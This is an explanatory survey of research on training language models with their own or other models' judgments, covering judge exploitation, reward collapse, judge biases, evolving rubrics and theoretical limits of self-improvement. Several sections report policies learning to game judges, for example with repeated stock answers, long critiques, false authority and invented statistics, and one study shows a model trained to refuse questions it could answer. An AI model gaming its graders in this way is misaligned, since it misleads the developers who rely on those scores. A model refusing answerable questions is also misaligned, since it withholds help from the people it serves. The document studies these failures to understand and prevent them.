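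The false acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so the overstatement can't exceed 1 − accuracy. The limit is 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time. A weak policy's accuracy can be overstated more because the policy produces more wrong answers for the judge to accept. When Zhou let the same model reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the overstatement after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the judge slightly understated its performance.

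In self-judged training, the judge can mislead a model most on the tasks where the model has most to gain, because 1 − accuracy is also the room for improvement. This risk depends on how hard a task is for the particular model being trained, which a benchmark's reputation may not reflect.

The limit is less reassuring about strong policies than it seems, because Zhou calculates it from the model's accuracy before training and so assumes that training won't lower that accuracy. If a model starts at 90% accuracy, its limit is 0.10 only while its accuracy stays at 90%.

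### Making the judge answer first

Zhou tried to make the judge harder to fool. Even when told to solve each problem itself and reject an answer if unsure, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In another version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which passed only if the two matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer in both versions.

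A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems that the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it judged, so the limit is about 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% therefore can't have been working independently. Reading the policy's solution had led it towards the same answer.

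The method also worked as a reward. Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, and the judge then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. This prevented the inflated pass rate, but the model's accuracy at mathematics hardly changed.

The judge in this experiment had an unusual advantage. It could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, which wasn't allowed to reason, solved about 20%. In ordinary self-judged training, the two have the same abilities, and a mistake that both make will pass, as it does in a majority vote. The judge may be wrong on nearly every problem that the policy gets wrong, which would raise the ceiling to almost 100%.

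A judge that can't do the task may get worse if it tries to solve the problem first. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs written by a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model. Solving the problem first reduced an 8-billion-weight judge's overstatement from 0.38 to 0.23, but increased the 1.7-billion-weight model's overstatement from 0.59 to 0.64 when it judged its own programs.

### Stories and advice

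A judge can grade a sum by working it out first and comparing answers, because correct answers match. If it wrote its own story and accepted only matching ones, it would reject everything. If it accepted similar stories instead, it would reward the kind it would have written, much as voting on plots would favor the most typical one.

A judge can commit to a standard before it reads an answer. Zhou suggests rubrics or tests that a program can run, but leaves both to future work. For a health question, the judge could first write down the correct dose and the symptoms that call for urgent care, then look for them in the answer. This comes close to the original method, since a dose either matches or doesn't. It would keep the judge from accepting a wrong dose because the answer is fluent, but it wouldn't help if the judge had learned the wrong dose.

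A judge can settle less in advance when it grades a story. It could list what the prompt requires, such as a lighthouse keeper, a lost letter and an ending that reverses the opening. It can then check that the reversal occurs, but it can decide whether the reversal is any good only after reading the story, when the writing can sway it. Fixed criteria did not prevent reward hacking when Motwani and colleagues trained a fiction model on rubric scores.

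A weaker kind of commitment, which suits any task, is for the judge to give its reasons before its score, so that it doesn't choose a number first and then defend it. Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that this change raised a judge's exact agreement with reference ratings of code quality from 42.6% to 51.9%, after four rounds of rewriting the rubric had brought no improvement. But the judge had read the code before giving its reasons, so its opinion was not independent in Zhou's sense.

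A critic is another option that doesn't need matching answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. With the judge alone, reward rose while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. They then trained the same model both to write solutions and to argue that the solutions were wrong, and the judge read both sides. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers.

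In early experiments, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left less room for detailed arguments. A critic might help with stories whose flaws are easy to confirm, such as contradictions. It would help less when readers could reasonably disagree about what counts as a flaw. But Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics.

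### Collapse after real progress

The policy in Zhou's experiment did not change, but longer training can undo a real improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K by asking the model whether each of its answers was correct and using the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the same as when they trained it with the correct answers. Part of this gain probably came from learning the required answer format, since the model had only been pretrained.

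Rentschler and Roberts then kept training well past that point. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions turned into formulas that had little to do with the problem, with the final answer repeated many times or declared to be the only logical conclusion. Adding three frozen models from other families and averaging all the verdicts made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. By the calculation above, a policy with 90% accuracy had little room for overstatement, but that room grew once training began to lower its accuracy.

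Majority voting can fail in the same way, although no judge reads the solutions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained on the true answers continued to improve. When accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This earns the maximum reward for agreement, because all 32 answers to a problem are identical. Training included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001.

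Taking the votes once, from the untrained model, made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. A stock answer then earned nothing unless it happened to match the stored one. Freezing a judge is less effective than storing an answer, because a frozen judge still reads new text and can still be misled by it. (Whether the judge should learn during training is a separate question.)

Training on only the easiest third of the problems also helped. It delayed the collapse even over three passes through the data, and results came close to those from training on the full set with true answers. The easy problems could be identified without an answer key, by how often the model's own answers agreed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems it is easier for a model to become consistent than correct, which fits Zhou's finding that policies are most exposed where they often fail.

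### What a few true answers can do

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts. Accuracy then stayed stable through the extended run, and it declined only slightly when they reduced the share to 1%.

Having true answers for 1% of prompts was nearly enough, which is surprising because a trick that fools the judge still works on the other 99%. The reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", and this may explain part of the result. If a stock phrase raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by only about 0.1. If the judge can see that the answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, the reward is about 9.2 lower than for an answer it is sure is correct. One loss of that size cancels almost 100 of the small gains. Rentschler and Roberts also left out GRPO's division by the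 spread of the scores, so large losses kept their size. A reward with a narrower range, such as a win rate, might need more true answers to have the same effect.

Shafayat and colleagues used correct answers only to decide when to stop training. They set aside 1% of the competition problems, about 170, and tracked the model's accuracy on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so almost any small set with correct answers would have worked. Stopping at the peak saves the best version of the model but doesn't fix the reward, so training can't usefully continue.

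For stories, the nearest thing to a true answer is a person's judgment of which one is better. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label, checking 1% of a run with 900,000 comparisons would cost at least $9,000, which a company could afford. But people would have to keep judging new outputs throughout training, because a reader's verdict applies only to the stories they read, unlike the answer to a sum, which can be used to check any number of later attempts. Readers also disagree with each other, so a small sample would detect a collapse more easily than a slow decline.

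### Biases that training can amplify

Researchers knew of many biases in model judges before anyone trained policies on those judges' verdicts at scale. One is that judges prefer their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked this preference to a model's ability to recognize its own text.

Judges can still favor their own outputs when they grade against a rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. In programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own work as with unrelated models' work, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. On the instruction-following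 test, most judges favored their own outputs, but the effect was statistically clear for only two of the twelve. The bias was stronger when judges compared two outputs directly. Combining several judges reduced it but did not remove it.

A general fondness for its own work cancels out when the same model writes every candidate, but leniency towards its particular mistakes does not.

A bias's importance also depends on whether the policy carries it over to new prompts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 runs that trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the model memorized that answer, but its answers to new questions hardly changed. Judges' preferences about the form of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs that tested it, a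 preference for long answers made the model's answers to new questions longer.

A judge's rejections can also affect how a model answers other questions of the same kind. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, while still naming those of existing countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had made it refuse questions it could still answer.

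Those 12 verdicts, out of 750 training questions, decided the outcome. When the policy was trained on a more lenient judge's verdicts, changing only those 12 by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%. The policy also refused most of the former capitals that its judges would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, and overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal it.

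These judges were not the models being trained, and the task had short answers. But if story-writing works similarly, training with a judge that scores second-person narrators slightly lower could produce a policy that never uses one, and an average quality score would not show it. The answers from Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model grew longer over training, which may be an example of such amplification.

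Testing the judge before training gives limited protection, especially when developers test it on the examples they used to tune it. Wahi adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 collections of code until its ratings on a five-point scale exactly matched the reference ratings in 80% of cases. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched the reference on only about 41% of the others. Engineers rated only the first 15 collections. A model tuned to match their ratings labeled the rest, and its errors may account for some of the drop. Both figures come from ordinary code, before any model had learned to please the judge.

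### Evidence from open-ended tasks

Like Zhou, Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they needed true answers to see the failure, although in practice a developer who had such answers would train on them directly. They also point out that a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that briefly reaches it. Because measuring the failure requires true answers, the lack of a similar measurement for stories doesn't show that stories are safe from it.

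The closest substitute for a measure of true quality is a stronger model's ratings. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used ratings from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate these ratings, then used the judges to train policies on general requests. When the judges scored outputs without reasoning first, the policies' rewards rose but gpt-oss-120b's ratings eventually fell. When the judges reasoned first, both the rewards and gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose, so reasoning seemed to solve the problem.

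When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had earned the high ratings by learning a systematic way to mislead judges. It also worked on gpt-oss-120b and on GPT-4.1, which is the usual judge for a public benchmark. In GPT-4.1's judgments, an 8-billion-weight Llama model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

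An outside model's approval is therefore weak evidence that self-judged training has improved a model's writing, even when the outside model is larger and from another company. The human readers in the studies of fiction and the spy game provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading what the model wrote, which any developer can do during training without an answer key.

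## Can the judge improve along with the model?

Training the judge along with the policy is the obvious way to stop the policy from exploiting a frozen judge, but the judge may then pick up the policy's habits and rate highly whatever the policy has started to write.

A changing judge also makes the reward harder to interpret. Suppose the average score of a model's stories rises from 6 to 7 out of 10. If the judge is frozen, either the stories have improved or the model has found something that the judge overrates. If the judge has been learning too, it may instead be giving higher scores to stories of the same quality. Having the judge compare stories with each other removes the effect of a general rise in scores, but its preferences can still drift towards the kind of story the model tends to write.

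### How a fixed reward goes stale

Even a judge that no policy fools can stop being useful once the policy meets its standards. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's writing before and after 120 steps of training under fixed rubrics. When outputs were scored by the share of checklist items they satisfied, the proportion of prompts on which all outputs scored the same rose from 19% to 53%. Such prompts give GRPO no training signal. When the judge gave continuous scores, that proportion fell from 50% to 34%. How quickly a judge stops being useful therefore depends partly on how its verdicts are converted into scores.

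Changing the criteria on a fixed schedule does not solve the problem. In one experiment, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single Qwen3-8B model alternately to write answers and to write rubrics. The share of prompts on which all answers earned the same reward stayed between 27% and 32% for 800 steps, then rose to 44% by step 1,000.

### Judging the judgments

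Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model learned most of its judging skill from human evaluations. In 2024, Wu and colleagues introduced Meta-Rewarding to try to train that skill without collecting more human evaluations. The model wrote answers, scored them, and then compared pairs of its own written evaluations to pick the better one. Wu and colleagues used DPO to train the model on both the preferred answers and the preferred evaluations. After four rounds, Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard.

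The comparison of evaluations was also biased. After one round of training, the model nearly always preferred the evaluation that gave the higher score, which pushed its scores towards the top of the five-point scale. Wu and colleagues stopped training the judging skill after the first two rounds and trained only the answers in the last two. More fundamentally, a model judging its own judgments brings in no new information. If it overrates confident answers, it will probably also prefer evaluations that overrate them.

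### Learning to judge from checkable tasks

Moonshot used checkable tasks to bring in outside information when it trained Kimi K2. According to the 2025 technical report, K2 ranks its own open-ended outputs by comparing pairs under written rubrics, while its judge keeps training on the policy's latest answers to problems that a checker can mark. The hope is that a judge that learns to recognize the policy's new mistakes in mathematics will also recognize its new mistakes in essays.

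Some judging skills plausibly carry over, such as noticing a contradiction or checking that a text meets every part of a request. Taste is a harder case, since a model doesn't learn whether an ending is moving by solving mathematics problems. The technical report presents the transfer as part of the design but includes no experiment that isolates it. It also says that the method may favor confident answers when the question is ambiguous or subjective.

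Direct evidence for the transfer is scarce. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write and judge in a single GRPO run that mixed preference pairs, checkable reasoning problems and open-ended instructions. The model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, against 83.55 for the separate reward model it replaced, and 44.84 on AlpacaEval, against 42.24 for a model trained with that reward model. Learning both jobs together evidently did no harm. But the preference pairs taught judging directly, so we can't tell from these results how much the checkable problems contributed. The results also don't show that a judge can become reliable by learning from its own verdicts alone.

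Even within mathematics, learning to solve problems may do little to improve a model's ability to judge solutions. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), reinforcement learning on hard problems made Qwen3-8B only marginally better at checking its own solutions. The spy game doesn't settle the question either, because its story detectors also had written quality criteria.

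### Finding errors with the solution in hand

A checker can establish that a solution is wrong, but it doesn't locate the mistake. Wu and Raghunathan found that a model that misses an error in its own work can often find it when it also sees a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two. They used this to train a better judge:

1. Qwen3-8B attempts a hard problem.
2. One copy of the judge reads the problem and the attempt, then writes a verdict and an explanation of any error.
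3. Another copy also sees the correct solution. For each word of the first copy's feedback, it gives the probabilities that it would have assigned to the possible next words.
4. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the informed copy's, and adds a reward for correct verdicts.

After training, the judge works without the reference solution. Wu and Raghunathan tested it by having it criticize a solver's solution, which the solver then revised, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time, accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions that the model had failed in every initial attempt, accuracy reached 21.0% with the trained judge and 2.1% with the untrained one.

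The untrained judge's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled, even though nobody was training the solver. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts helped slightly. Adding GPT-5.2's grades for the quality of the judge's feedback to the reward had little effect, so even grades from a much stronger model were a poor substitute for the reference solution.

Better feedback also helped train the solver. Wu and Raghunathan took a solver that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve and continued training it with criticism from the frozen judge. On the easier of the two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy on the first attempt, before any criticism, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Rewards were still based on the correct answers, so the judge could mislead the solver but could not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. Much of this benefit did not require a trained judge.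 Across both sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the solver criticized itself during training, and to 31.2% with the trained judge.

A story has no reference solution in this sense, and a judge trained with a prize-winning story as its reference might learn to mark down anything unlike it. The method fits parts of other open-ended tasks better. For example, a judge could check medical advice against a clinical guideline to find a wrong dose or a missing warning, though someone would have to supply a suitable guideline for every training prompt. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method extends to open-ended tasks.

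### Rubrics that change during training

Developers can also leave the judge's weights alone and change the criteria it applies. The method of Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, trains one model both to answer prompts and to write new criteria for its answers. For each prompt, a training step works like this:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. The same policy reads the answers and the existing criteria, then proposes four sets of new criteria aimed at differences that the existing ones miss.
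3. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are false, redundant or impossible to measure.
4. The frozen gpt-oss-120b applies the surviving criteria to all eight answers.
5. An answer's reward combines its score on the original rubric, which never changes, with its score on the newer criteria. A set of criteria earns reward for being valid, for separating the answers, and for ranking them much as the other sets do.
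6. GRPO updates the policy on both jobs. The set that agrees best with the others joins a store of up to ten criteria for that prompt, and criteria that every answer satisfies drop out.

One prompt asked how to store insulin. The original rubric covered refrigeration and a general limit of 28 days at room temperature. One of the policy's answers mentioned that a particular long-acting insulin keeps for 56 days, so the policy added a criterion that answers should give storage times for different types of insulin.

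Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the trained models on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science. Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3 before training, 52.9 after training with fixed rubrics and 56.3 with EvoRubric. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B wrote the new criteria, the average was only 53.2, so changing the criteria was not enough by itself. When Guan and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for good criteria but kept the rest of the method, its HealthBench score was 41.6 instead of 45.1.

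Three annotators compared EvoRubric's answers to 50 medical prompts with those of the model with the untrained criteria writer. They preferred EvoRubric's answers on 42% of prompts and the other model's on 28%. EvoRubric's largest advantages were in conciseness and relevance. The two were almost level on factual correctness, at 40% and 38%, so the new criteria seem to have improved how the answers read more than their accuracy.

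Annotators checked the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts after each of four passes through the training data, and their findings show what the frozen copy of the starting model contributes.

| Invalid criteria | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the frozen copy | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without it | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

Without the copy, the model still earned reward when its sets of criteria agreed with each other, but two fifths of the stored criteria became invalid. Agreement can't expose a mistake that all the sets share, just as a majority vote can't. The trained model also scored below the untrained one on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test (47.8 against 49.3), but stayed well ahead on HealthBench. This is the clearest evidence here that a model's standards can drift when nothing keeps them fixed. Invalid criteria also increased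 slowly with the copy present, perhaps because the model was learning which bad criteria the copy would accept.

### When to change the criteria, and what else to change

Chen et al. and Li et al. later designed two other systems that change the reward during training. All three systems freeze the model that applies the criteria, but they differ in what else connects the reward to something outside the policy.

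| Method | Writes new criteria | Applies them | Other fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | The policy | gpt-oss-120b | The original rubric and a copy of the starting model |
| Chen and colleagues | The policy | Qwen3-1.7B | Earlier verdicts on stored pairs of answers |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | None, but GPT-5.4 is not trained |

Chen and colleagues change the rubric only when it stops distinguishing between different answers. If a prompt's answers earn nearly equal rewards, a program measures how much their wording and meaning differ. It skips answers that are alike, but if they differ, the rubric has failed to distinguish them, and the program stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Once enough prompts have high, nearly equal scores, training switches from the policy to the rubric writer, which earns reward for criteria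 that lead the judge to score the two stored answers further apart. Training returns to the policy when the rubrics stop improving.

The method's weak point is that it relies on the old rubric to decide which stored answer is better, and by assumption that rubric could barely tell the answers apart. If the small difference in score was noise, training teaches the rubric writer to justify an arbitrary choice. The results suggest that enough of these choices were right for training to help. On RewardBench 2, whose labels were not used in training, the rubrics scored 49.2, compared with 46.0 for those from the fixed schedule. The policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 under the fixed schedule. But those benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, so they provide little evidence about stories or advice.

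Li and colleagues argue that changing the criteria is often not enough, because the way scores are combined can also be at fault. A response with invented statistics may fail a new criterion about evidence and still get a high average. They scored 20 responses that claimed false authority or resembled other reward hacks. A checklist gave these responses an average of 0.96 out of 1, a continuous scale gave 0.71, and a method that subtracted points for flaws gave 0.42.

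Their system therefore lets GPT-5.4 revise the whole reward, including the criteria, the type of scoring and the formula that combines the scores. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 reads recent outputs and their scores, looks for a failure and proposes several repairs. The program scores the same outputs with the current reward and each repaired version. It adopts a repaired version only if it corrects the failure without disturbing scores that were already sound.

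Three outside models scored the resulting Qwen3-4B policies. On role-play, the average was 60.9 before training, 60.0 after training with fixed rubrics for each prompt and 65.7 with the changing reward. Changing only the criteria gave 61.2. A new run that used the successful run's final reward system throughout scored 60.6, so a reward that works well late in training was a poor one to start with, and the order of the changes mattered. Scores differed much less on writing, with 57.0 for the changing reward and 56.5 for fixed rubrics.

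Some changes to a rubric make training worse. In experiments on video scripts, *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted two earlier methods for revising criteria, and both did slightly worse than fixed rubrics. The paper's own method replaces a criterion only when every current output gets full marks on it. This raised the average score from 72.0 to 75.8 when the new criteria described flaws to avoid, but only to 74.0 when they described qualities to aim for. A criterion that describes a flaw leaves the model free to fix it in any way, which may suit tasks with many good answers.

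A rubric criterion can't separate better answers from worse ones if every answer meets it or none does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, have the model being trained write some answers with the rubric in view and some without it. They tighten criteria that all the answers meet and loosen those that none meet even with the rubric in view. With a fixed judge, Qwen3-8B averaged 66.4 on seven benchmarks when trained this way and 64.0 when trained with fixed rubrics. Loosening a criterion gives the model a reachable target, but it also rewards work that the original standard would have failed.

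### Testing a new judge before using it

A developer can require each revised judge to pass a test before it replaces the current one. *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing any model's weights. The judge is a short program that lists criteria, uses a fixed language model to score each one, and combines the scores. It is revised together with the harness, which consists of the instructions and stored experience that shape how the working model handles later tasks.

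The test consists of pairs of answers with a known difference. A model takes an answer and damages one property, for instance by deleting required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. The undamaged answer is better in that respect by construction, so no person has to label the pair. Pairs with the same kind of damage form a family, and each candidate judge gets a score that depends on its worst family:

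J = 2 × (share of pairs judged correctly) − 1

driving capacity = ¼ × the lowest J in any family

Suppose one judge is right on 95%, 90% and 55% of the pairs in three families, and another is right on 75%, 75% and 72%. The first has the higher average, 80% against 74%, but the second is chosen because its driving capacity is 0.11 and the first's is 0.025. The first judge does little better than chance on one kind of flaw, and a policy could exploit that weakness even though the average hides it.

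In use, the model drafts an answer, the judge identifies the answer's weakest point, and the model makes one repair. The repaired answer replaces the draft only if the judge scores it higher by a set margin, and only then can a general lesson from the repair enter the harness. At scheduled points, candidate judges compete with the current one on the same families of pairs. A replacement must improve on the worst family, win more held-out pairs than it loses against the current judge, and not do much worse on any family.

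Averaged over six open-ended benchmarks, a larger Qwen model preferred the method's answers to the working model's ordinary ones 59.0% of the time when the working model was Qwen3-8B, and 57.2% when it was a 27-billion-weight model. Revising the judge accounts for a modest part of this improvement. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model's figure was 58.3% with the full method, 56.6% when the first judge was not revised, and 50.8% when the model could not repair its current answer.

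Planted flaws are useful only if they resemble the flaws in real answers. Some evidence suggests they do. In two updates on a story-writing benchmark, the new judges did much better on the planted flaws and also improved by 10.2 and 4.7 percentage points at choosing between natural pairs of stories. But subtle flaws are harder to plant than obvious ones like a missing ending, because making a good ending subtly dull takes the same judgment the test is meant to measure. The method also draws on stronger models. A 35-billion-weight model does the judging, and some criteria come from comparing the working model's answers with a larger model's.

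Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, test candidate judges against people's decisions instead. Their system searches for better AI agents by having agents edit their own code. It uses one fixed judge for a stretch of the search while candidate judges develop alongside it. A candidate replaces the current judge only if it does better on a fixed set of outside labels, such as human grades for mathematical proofs or decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. The system then discards every score that depended on the old judge, because scores from different judges are not comparable.

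In paper writing, where no checker exists, this raised the share of papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers from 21.8% to 40.5%. On a programming benchmark with tests, adding a changing code reviewer raised the pass rate from 75.0% to 82.1%. The programming gain is more trustworthy because the tests are a true measure of success.

A fixed set of labels can become outdated because it describes old work. A judge may agree with people about human-written papers and still be too lenient with papers written by the current agents. Iacob and colleagues add papers to the test that a since-replaced reviewer had accepted, and reward new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewers were equally strict with human and AI papers. However, the method assumes that the added papers deserved rejection. As the agents improve, some of these papers will not, and only new human decisions could identify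 which.

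## How long can improvement from self-judgment continue?

Even if changing the judge keeps the reward informative, the model may have nothing left to gain. Song and colleagues tested how quickly the gains run out by repeating the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. In each round, a model answered GSM8K problems, reasoned about whether each answer was correct, and trained on the answers it accepted. The generation-verification gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. It fell about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest, and the pattern was the same on MATH problems.

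When the 7B model judged answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" instead of by a reasoned verdict, its generation-verification gap nearly vanished after one round. Filtering by this probability pushes accuracy on each question toward 0% or 100% at once, whereas filtering by reasoned verdicts improves accuracy slightly on most questions and leaves room for improvement in the next round.

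Improvement doesn't always stop after two or three rounds. Those rounds were large updates, and the judge applied the same test in each. Motwani and colleagues' fiction model was still improving after 1,000 small steps, with new criteria added during training.

### Fewer kinds of answer

Song and colleagues also tracked Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right, over the rounds. In the 7B model, it rose when K was small, so the first attempt was more likely to be right, but it fell when K was large.

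Training can raise a model's first-attempt accuracy while lowering its chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts. This can happen if the model gets better at easy questions and worse at hard ones. Suppose training raises its accuracy on one question from 60% to 95% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average first-attempt accuracy rises from 31% to 48%, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, averaged over the two questions, falls from 93% to 55%.

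A gap of zero can hide many unsolved questions, because the model's answers also stop varying in quality on questions it always gets wrong. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize rare correct answers, so training converges on common wrong ones. In fiction, the policy could similarly stop writing an unusual kind of story because the judge undervalues it. A better judge introduced later couldn't select such stories, because they would no longer be among the candidates.

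A fallible judge may not be the only cause. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a loop on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds and scored the model's answers against the correct ones. At several points, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 new problems.

| Round | First attempt correct | At least one of eight correct | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
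|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Here the model's first attempts also got worse, so it wasn't just trading variety for reliability. Correct answers don't always lead to this decline, since Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving when they trained it on true answers. The results differ possibly because loops like Wang and colleagues' generate their own questions as well as their answers, so both can narrow.

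### Sharpening what the model already rates highly

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) theorise that self-judged training moves probability towards the outputs that the model already rates highest, which they call sharpening. The rating can be any score that the model produces without outside help, including a written verdict. Their proofs use the simplest such score, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole output.

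A model may need training to produce its own most probable output because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it divides its probability evenly among ten continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it gives one continuation 90% of the probability, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most probable next token leads to one of the 6% answers. This is a clear case of the gap between judging and producing, because the model can easily calculate the probability of any answer it is given, but finding the most probable one can require an enormous search.

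Training can shorten the search only if the best-rated output turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues express this condition as a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability that the starting model writes its highest-rated output)

If that probability is 1%, the prompt contributes 100 to the average, which is also the average number of draws needed for the output to appear. A few difficult prompts can dominate the average. For example, if the probability is 50% on nine prompts out of ten and 0.1% on the tenth, C is about 102.

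They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling from the starting model and reading off probabilities needs a number of samples of at least about

C × log(number of candidate models) / ε²

where ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail, and the formula leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. Doubling C doubles the cost, and halving the failure rate quadruples it. Fine-tuning on the best of N outputs nearly achieves this minimum, with N of the order of C/ε. With C at 100 and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, that means around 1,000 outputs per prompt.

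Taken literally, the condition is practically impossible to meet for stories. If a model gives the most probable token 90% at every step, a 500-token story made of those tokens has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. Huang and colleagues also prove versions that require only a nearly best output, and these need much less coverage. For fiction, the relevant figure is the chance of drawing any story that the judge would place near the top. If that chance is 2%, a group of eight stories contains one only 15% of the time, and in the other groups training can only reinforce a worse story.

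Huang and colleagues found that deliberate exploration is one way around the limit. They analyze a reinforcement learning method that adds a bonus for trying responses it has learned little about. For some simple classes of model, this reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in the size of the problem to polynomial. It works because, in those classes, the method can use each response to learn about many others, including ones the model hardly ever writes. The proof also requires the best output to be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed factor. It is an open question whether large language models have enough of this structure.

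Their experiments show that a model's own probabilities can carry information about the quality of its answers. Picking the most probable of up to 50 answers beat drawing one answer at random for every combination of model and task they tried. They then fine-tuned two small models on answers picked this way. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, compared with the model before fine-tuning when it always chose the most probable next token. These figures are for the best version saved during training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

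Selecting more strongly for probable answers sometimes made the answers worse. Short answers tend to be more probable because their probability is a product of fewer token probabilities, and GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on GSM8K because the selected answers left out their reasoning. The theory of sharpening explains how a model comes to produce outputs it rates highly, whether or not they are good. The assumption that they are good comes from experiments.

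### A curve that levels off

Coverage limits what one round can reach. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model the course of many rounds with two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary response, measured by the negative logarithm of its probability. U_v is the same figure for a response that the model has picked from several, first discarding those it scored poorly and then taking the one with the highest probability per token. Lower is better for both. The difference between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives the improvement:

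rate of change of U_s = −α × (k × G − b)

rate of change of U_v = −β × (k × G − b)

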